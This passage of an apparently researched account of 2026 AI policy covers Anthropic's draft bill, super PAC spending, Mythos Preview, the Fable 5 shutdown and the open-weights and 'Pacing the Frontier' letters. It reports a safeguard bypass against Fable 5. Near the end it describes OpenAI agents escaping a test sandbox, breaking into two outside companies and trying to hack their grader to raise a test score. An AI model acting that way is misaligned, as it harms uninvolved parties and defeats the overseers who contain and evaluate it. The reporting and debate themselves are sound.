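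If an evaluator found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but knew of nobody planning to use it that way, Commerce might fail to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. The court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 1047, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

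Hashim, who writes for Transformer, found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock predicted they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thought its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

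Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had been supporting strict outside tests in Massachusetts. Critics attributed the shift to fear of the federal government, which had punished the company over military uses of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it could enforce them against everyone. The draft's court-order requirement is a reasonable protection against an official with a grudge, but it also protected every other developer, including reckless ones.

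Anthropic's head of federal affairs soon conceded that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December, in the post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei wrote that the text was too broad on pre-emption, that his staff should not have packaged it to look like a complete bill, and that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility. He also said he had never read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reported these admissions and added that some congressional offices had asked for the text.

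Amodei still rejected the charge that Anthropic had abandoned strict regulation. He described the draft as an early attempt to put one of the company's published proposals into legal language, and said he would have read every word twice if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law. He also defended the use of courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models can approve them carelessly, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge may become more rigorous. This may be true of a court process in general, but it does not answer Calvin's complaint about what the court would weigh under this draft.

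By then Amodei had also clarified his position on state laws. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in his November essay he wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. The safety advocates' public attack on Anthropic seems to have produced a better proposal, which is some evidence that quarrels within the community are not always harmful.

Amodei argues that those same advocates unintentionally helped to build the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026 by pushing an overly strong bill in 2024 and making it a partisan cause on social media. It is hard to know how much this mattered. Investors had their own reasons to organise, and they spent millions against Bores even after Hochul had weakened his law.

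### Money in the 2026 elections

The coalition worked mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 and wanted light regulation under a single set of national rules. Public First formed months later to oppose it and push for stronger safeguards. Both ran separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

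| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on races for Congress | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest known individual donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Peter Lofgren of Anthropic, $1 million |
| New York's 12th district | $8.2 million against Bores | $15.0 million for Bores |
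| Next largest race | $5.2 million for Darline Graham, South Carolina | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, North Carolina |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The figures for Public First combine those for its Democratic arm, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, and its Republican arm, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, both as of 1 December. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

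Anthropic's part in this is harder to trace than Andreessen's. In February it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit connected to the network (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). But Public First Action supplied about $23 million of the $29 million that the network's two party arms had raised by the end of September, and it does not have to name its donors. Even if it kept to Anthropic's condition, the gift could have covered other costs and freed other donors' money for campaigns.

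Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the individual donors to Public First's lead committee, although the OpenAI employee gave only $5,000.

Bores, Public First's largest investment, lost the Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent nearly two dollars supporting him for every dollar Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not get an opponent of regulation nominated. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the only race up to then in which the two sides had directly opposed each other.

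Leading the Future did little better in November. Graham, the candidate it spent the most on in a competitive general election, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. The networks' overall win rates look better because they put much of their money into safe seats. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) describes the same practice in the cryptocurrency industry, where super PACs back likely winners to reward allies and improve their record.

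Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These results are weak evidence of how people see extinction risk or transparency laws. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left, and the threat of spending it may influence legislators it never targets.

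These totals leave out some of the money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, far more than its super PACs had disclosed. One affiliate runs issue campaigns and can keep its donors secret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and a few donors on both sides, and argues that this gives a very small group too much say over rules that affect everyone.

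### OpenAI's subpoenas

While Encode was campaigning for SB 53 in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin made this public in October, saying the company had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other non-profits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, a small watchdog that had campaigned against the company's plan to restructure.

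OpenAI said the subpoenas were a normal part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief that supported part of Musk's case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was secretly funding its critics. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

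A company can reasonably ask who paid for a brief filed against it. The subpoenas' request for messages about SB 53 is harder to justify, because the bill had little to do with Musk's claims. The bill still became law the next month, but answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time that a group with a few staff may not have.

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would damage start-ups. Axios reports that he and other critics make the same charge about OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings on open-weight models, since restrictions could make it harder for competitors to release models.

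The state laws give limited support to his version. Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue avoids most duties even if it trains a very large model, and a company that trains a smaller model has none. DeepSeek's R1 and the larger gpt-oss model were each trained with at most a twentieth of the threshold computing power. SB 53 also lets developers publish weights and does not make them responsible for every modified copy. Anthropic, by contrast, has to comply in full. The exemptions protect small developers, but they also leave out dangerous models trained with little computing power, a gap Newsom had criticised in SB 1047.

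Audits would cost more. If one round of tests costs $2 million, a company would pay $2 million a year for yearly tests, $4 million for tests every six months and $6 million for tests every four months. That $6 million is 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.012% for one with $50 billion. A Massachusetts critic quoted by MASSterList thought audits would favour "Big Tech" for this reason. His argument applies mainly to companies just large enough to be covered, since the September proposal targeted large developers.

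Google and OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts tests, though they could easily have afforded them. If strict rules mainly protected large companies from small ones, both companies would have had a reason to support the tests. Regulatory capture is still possible in a subtler form, because a company that already tests its models carefully gains when the law forces less careful rivals to spend as much, and Anthropic was already publishing frameworks and risk reports. That advantage would not make the rule a bad one, since any law that requires good practice costs least for companies that already follow it.

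Amodei says he read the economic theory of regulatory capture in 2024 and concluded that the problem is real in some industries, but that critics mostly have no basis for applying it to AI. He is hardly neutral, since closed labs stand to gain if governments restrict open-weight models, even if the labs' safety concerns are sound. The leaked draft is stronger evidence of self-interest, but it does not fit Sacks's account, because it would have made it harder to block a dangerous model, no matter who had built it. Leading the Future's donors were also trying to shape the law to suit companies they owned or had invested in, so the charge of regulatory capture fits them at least as well.

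The best confirmation would be internal documents showing that a lab had chosen a threshold or a test because of its expected effect on smaller competitors. A pattern of supporting costly duties for open developers while resisting equally protective duties for itself would also be evidence against a lab. After the laws take effect, researchers could check whether smaller companies delay models or stop training them while the largest continue as before. There is little to measure so far, because SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026 and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028 at the earliest.

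## Restricted models and the open-weights letter, April to August 2026

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three examples. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

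Anthropic expected other developers to match this soon, and it wanted defenders to repair important software first. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic planned to release models this strong to everyone only once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

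By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. As Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most of these new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This was a more generous version of what OpenAI had done with GPT-2, when it named only four outside research groups as partners. But Anthropic still decided who counted as a defender, and it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. People also could not check, report and repair flaws as fast as they were being found. Anthropic thought many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had about that long to catch up.

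### How big the advance was

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and its release had not led to disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), two skills that the argument had mixed up.

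Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several of the tests were too easy to separate them. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

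The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had paid for much more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

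Some people who had publicised the danger were unsure too. A few weeks after making a video about Mythos for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the title question of *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

Epoch AI's distinction affects the case for withholding the model. If older models could already find most flaws, the thousands of discoveries Anthropic advertised are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous. Its skill at writing exploits is better evidence, because attackers need a working exploit. Defenders also benefit from having one, since it proves that a flaw is real, but they can often repair the flaw without it.

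### Amodei asks for a power to block releases

In early June Dario Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which changed Anthropic's position on regulation. The company had not co-authored the 2023 paper that proposed licensing, and in 2024 it had objected to SB 1047's penalties for bad safety plans that had caused no harm. Amodei wrote that nobody knew then what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. Anthropic had therefore backed transparency laws, which would at least produce evidence for better rules later. He thought Mythos Preview had supplied that evidence.

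Amodei proposed to treat frontier models like aircraft, which a regulator must certify before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four dangers and protect it against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He was also open to tougher rules if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

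He had not decided whether a government agency or private firms, authorised and inspected by the government, would do the testing. Critics of the draft law that leaked in October objected that private evaluators would compete by being lenient.

### The June order and the shutdown

President Trump had meanwhile chosen a voluntary system. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), required officials to create a classified test of AI hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help select. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence.

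On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut down both models for everyone.

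Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and David Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. It warned that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases by frontier labs.

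When Anthropic later tested its claim, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in the Amazon report. If the tests were sound, they are a fairly strong argument that the marginal risk was low, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. The government did not publish its own evidence.

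The legal basis was plausible but untested, because no one had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. Export rules cover information as well as goods, and showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. But Rozenshtein doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing rules did not cover it.

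About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models.

The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how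 many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

The government took two models off the market ten days after disclaiming any licensing power. Amodei had asked for a similar power, but with outside testing and legal limits, both of which were missing here. The shutdown also gave people who depended on closed models a reason to want copies that nobody could switch off.

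### July, day by day

On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. In blind comparisons by the testing company Arena, developers preferred its front-end code (the code for the part of a website that users see) to that of Fable 5 and every other leading American model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early demonstrations might overstate its reliability. The model cost about $12 per million tokens, which was not especially cheap.

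On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again trying to ban advanced Chinese models. American companies had been adopting them to save money.

On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said that Chinese progress showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, and that it was not an argument against openness. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, feared that researchers would lose models they could study and modify freely.

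On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". The 25 initial signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that these three companies, which sell closed models, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI signed within about a day, and on 25 July Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed it among 32 signatories.

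**25 and 26 July.** Google signed the open-weights letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This left Anthropic as the only large American frontier lab that had not signed. Sacks wrote that Anthropic would not stop "until they kneecap open source", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

On 27 July, Moonshot published K3's weights. The same day, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website to the letter, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The next day, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, published a separate letter about slowing AI development.

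The open-weights letter had 235 signatories on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 on 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most signatories were companies that build on other people's models or sell the computers that run them.

### The letter and Amodei's reply

| Subject | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
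|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Opposed | Opposed: hostile armies and criminals would ignore a ban on use by US businesses |
| Benefits | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Mostly agrees |
| Loss of control | Nobody can recall released weights, and modified copies are hard to trace | Agrees, and adds that it is very hard to apply safeguards or monitor use |
| Closed models | A few closed models are single points of failure, and outsiders may not see them fail | Does not answer this directly |
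| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as strong as the attackers' | Open models may well help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Distillation | Normal practice; use targeted laws against unlawful copying | Crack down on industrial-scale operations |
| Tests before release | Not among their requests; they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

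One government letter had recently cut off every Fable 5 customer in an afternoon, which illustrated the signatories' worry about single points of failure. A company running its own copy of an open model would not have been affected. But outages are temporary, and this one lasted less than three weeks. Once criminals have copied a model's weights, nobody can end the misuse. For most models an outage is the more likely harm, but for a model that could help start a pandemic, an irreversible release is much worse.

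In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Mozilla, which signed the letter, doubted that closed labs have as much control as they suggest. He argued that a lab can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. He is right that Anthropic can't switch off Kimi K3. But the White House was accusing Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to access American models, so some adversaries evidently do become customers, and a lab can at least look for them and shut them out.

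Both sides could cite real cases about cyber defence. After a breach at Hugging Face, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so GLM-5.2 analysed it and reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Anthropic's filters block many requests that are probably harmless, and its June repair made them stricter. Vetted access solves this for the organisations a lab approves, but a small company under attack may not have time to apply.

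Amodei's best counterexample is biology, where he expects that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. The signatories discussed only software and cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw in a day. Their case for openness may therefore hold for hacking but not for pandemics, and a single rule for all open models would suit neither risk.

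The two sides were closer on distillation than the headlines suggested. The signatories accepted that unlawful copying was a legitimate concern, and Amodei approvingly cited their call for targeted measures. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration also treated small or authorised distillation as normal and objected to industrial-scale copying through fake accounts or in breach of a company's terms. The two sides still disagreed over how much distillation mattered. Amodei thinks it lets Chinese labs come within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. Supporters of open models fear that officials will call distillation theft and then restrict models built without it.

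The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when K3 appeared, so any copying from that model must have come late in K3's development. It could still have mattered, because distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch. Anthropic's account records would be the best evidence. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted that critics called Anthropic an awkward accuser because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

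The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company had complained that the government was taking a model away from defenders even though other models could do the same things, and in July it would not sign a letter making much the same case for open weights. But the model Anthropic had wanted to keep selling was one it could still monitor and withdraw, which it could not do after publishing the weights. Amodei also applied the June argument to Chinese models, writing that a ban would mostly stop law-abiding businesses.

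Both sides had a commercial interest in their positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and it would lose customers under Amodei's first proposal, to stop selling powerful chips to China. Anthropic sells access to closed models. The Decoder reported that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power, with security added on.

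### What a test could settle

Amodei wanted tests to determine whether an open model adds danger. For hacking, testers could measure this fairly directly. They would remove a model's safeguards and give two teams the same model, budget and software. One team would look for ways to break in while the other found and repaired flaws. The testers would then repeat the contest with the best existing open model to measure what the new one adds. They would also have to count the time users take to install a repair, or the result would make the defenders look more effective than they are.

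Such a test would be more informative than a score for hacking ability, which measures how strong a model is but not whom it helps. It would not settle every case, because a bank can repair its systems much faster than a rural hospital.

Biological risk is harder to test because nobody can run the attack. Testers can only measure how far people with modest training get on harmless substitutes, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial of this kind gave ambiguous results. A rule that blocks only models with demonstrated harm would allow a release when the tests are inconclusive. Amodei's proposal would block a model that testing showed to be unacceptably risky, but he does not explain in his reply what should happen when the results are inconclusive. Flu researchers disagreed over the same question in 2014.

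A test required only in the United States would also not cover the Chinese developer Moonshot. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global, including in China, and hoped that Beijing would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten China too. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* rejected both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and recommended that the United States gather evidence about them.

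### After the letter

The administration did not ban Chinese models that summer. The Decoder reported that industry officials expected no hard measures before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, so diplomacy may have delayed them as much as the letter did. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) listed options officials had considered, including cutting companies off from American technology and making US firms that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Nvidia launched an alliance for open security tools on 27 July with 37 members, and it soon had more than 230.

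In August the government finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Fable 5. American closed models now faced something close to licensing while the rules for Chinese open models were still under negotiation, which was nearly the reverse of what Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking.

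The quarrel among American companies did not cause this gap. Anthropic's limited release could work only until someone else published a comparable model, and Moonshot had never agreed to wait. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been united, the United States might have had a clearer rule, but none of them could have stopped the release of K3.

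## The call to pace AI development, July to December 2026

On 21 July 2026, three days before the open-weights letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. No one had told the agents to do this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

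The damage was small, but this time the victims were companies with no part in the test. Safety researchers had warned for years about systems that pursue a goal in ways their developers never intended. Altman, who had complained in 2023 that the pause letter lacked technical nuance, soon said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

### The employees' request

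On 28 July, employees of the AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They added that society might need to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technology and forms of governance that would let society "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

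The list of names grew quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the day of publication. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes a saved copy of the first day's list, on which 267 people, nearly a quarter, kept their names private.

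The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who once called open-sourcing AI unwise. Jacob Coxon signed about six weeks before resigning from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, but Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

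Andrew Trask compared the names on the evening of 28 July with each company's headcount on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn headcounts depend on what people write in their profiles, and they include staff who don't work on training models. The Google count probably overstates the number of DeepMind signatories, since akrolsmir's copy lists at least one from Google Cloud. The letter was also less than a day old, so a missing signature is weak evidence of what that person thought. Support was much stronger among senior researchers than the percentages suggest, and it was about five times as common at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind.

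### A wording that people could share

Mowshowitz thinks the drafters made three good choices. They separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, they wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and they did not specify how bad the danger might be. This meant people who doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary could sign alongside people who wanted one immediately.

The signatories disagreed widely in their comments. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, could imagine an indefinite ban on AI development. Another colleague, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Jason Wolfe wanted labs to start by being more transparent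 about training and the models they use internally, because voters cannot decide on a pace they know nothing about.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who had called for a treaty against superintelligence, reviewed the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and liked its frankness about automated research, but he thought most of it was too soft. He found the opening line, that a better future with AI is not guaranteed, an odd way to describe a field whose experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

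Soares objected most sharply to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean the current problem of models breaking out of tests, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He also thought "security measures" would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the "option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

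Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too, but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". He admitted that the ambiguity was deliberate. Both men are probably right about the wording's effects. It produced the largest public statement of concern that lab employees had made, and it left open the question they disagreed about most, how much danger would justify slowing or stopping development. Tim Fist, another commentator, pointed out that the letter neither described the interventions its signatories had in mind nor offered evidence that would convince a legislator.

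The request also went to the government, so the signatories' employers could endorse it without changing their own conduct. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back. He also doubted that Washington would hand decisions about AI to an international body. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed. He wrote that officials know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

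### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models now, without halting training. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that models at his company, Anthropic, were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

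The Hugging Face incident also worried Amodei. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he thought every lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

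He proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. A tester who receives a finished model a few weeks before release can't see whether the company rushed an earlier stage or is already using a stronger model internally. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests why such oversight matters to rivals as well as to the public, since a lab has less reason to hold back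 if a competitor can speed up in secret.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The present arrangement is somewhat weaker, because bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. METR's published assessment in November also showed the limits of access. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The evaluators had seen this evidence, but readers had to trust their account of what it showed.

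Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He argued that models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anybody in a serious way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he said, can teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two would be well spent. This is a good argument about alignment research, but a weaker one about the auditors, regulators and tracking of computing power that the pause letter had also called for. Those take years to set up, and Amodei was now asking for them in some form himself.

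### Supporters and opponents

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the September essay within hours. Parekh also counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter. Nadella objected to a few firms controlling the technology.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf (2026) made a similar point. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every lab slows down by the same amount, the leader stays in front. A rule that blocks models above a certain level of danger would instead affect the leader first, but a lab's rivals would still want someone other than that lab to choose the level.

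Many advocacy groups agreed that companies should not set the rules. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter to the Senate. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to audit the companies, and states to be free to go further. Some of these groups had spent years on extinction risk and others on consumer rights or family life, but they all signed a letter calling the risks from the most advanced systems "plausibly existential".

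Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang opposed the call at once. He and Amodei had long argued about China and open models, and Amodei's plan would keep export controls on chips, which limit Nvidia's sales. Yann LeCun did not believe in the danger and mocked Amodei's old fears about GPT-2. David Sacks had accused Anthropic since 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, and he made the same charge against Amodei's later legislative proposals, Axios reported in December. President Trump also opposed the call, and Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax.

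Mark Zuckerberg also opposed it, although 62 Meta employees had signed the July letter on its first day. They included Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research; and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk. Signing did not mean backing Amodei, since the letter asked only for the means to slow down. Still, Zuckerberg rejected the first serious proposal to slow down after Meta's chief scientist had publicly asked for the means to do so.

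### China, antitrust and stopping alone

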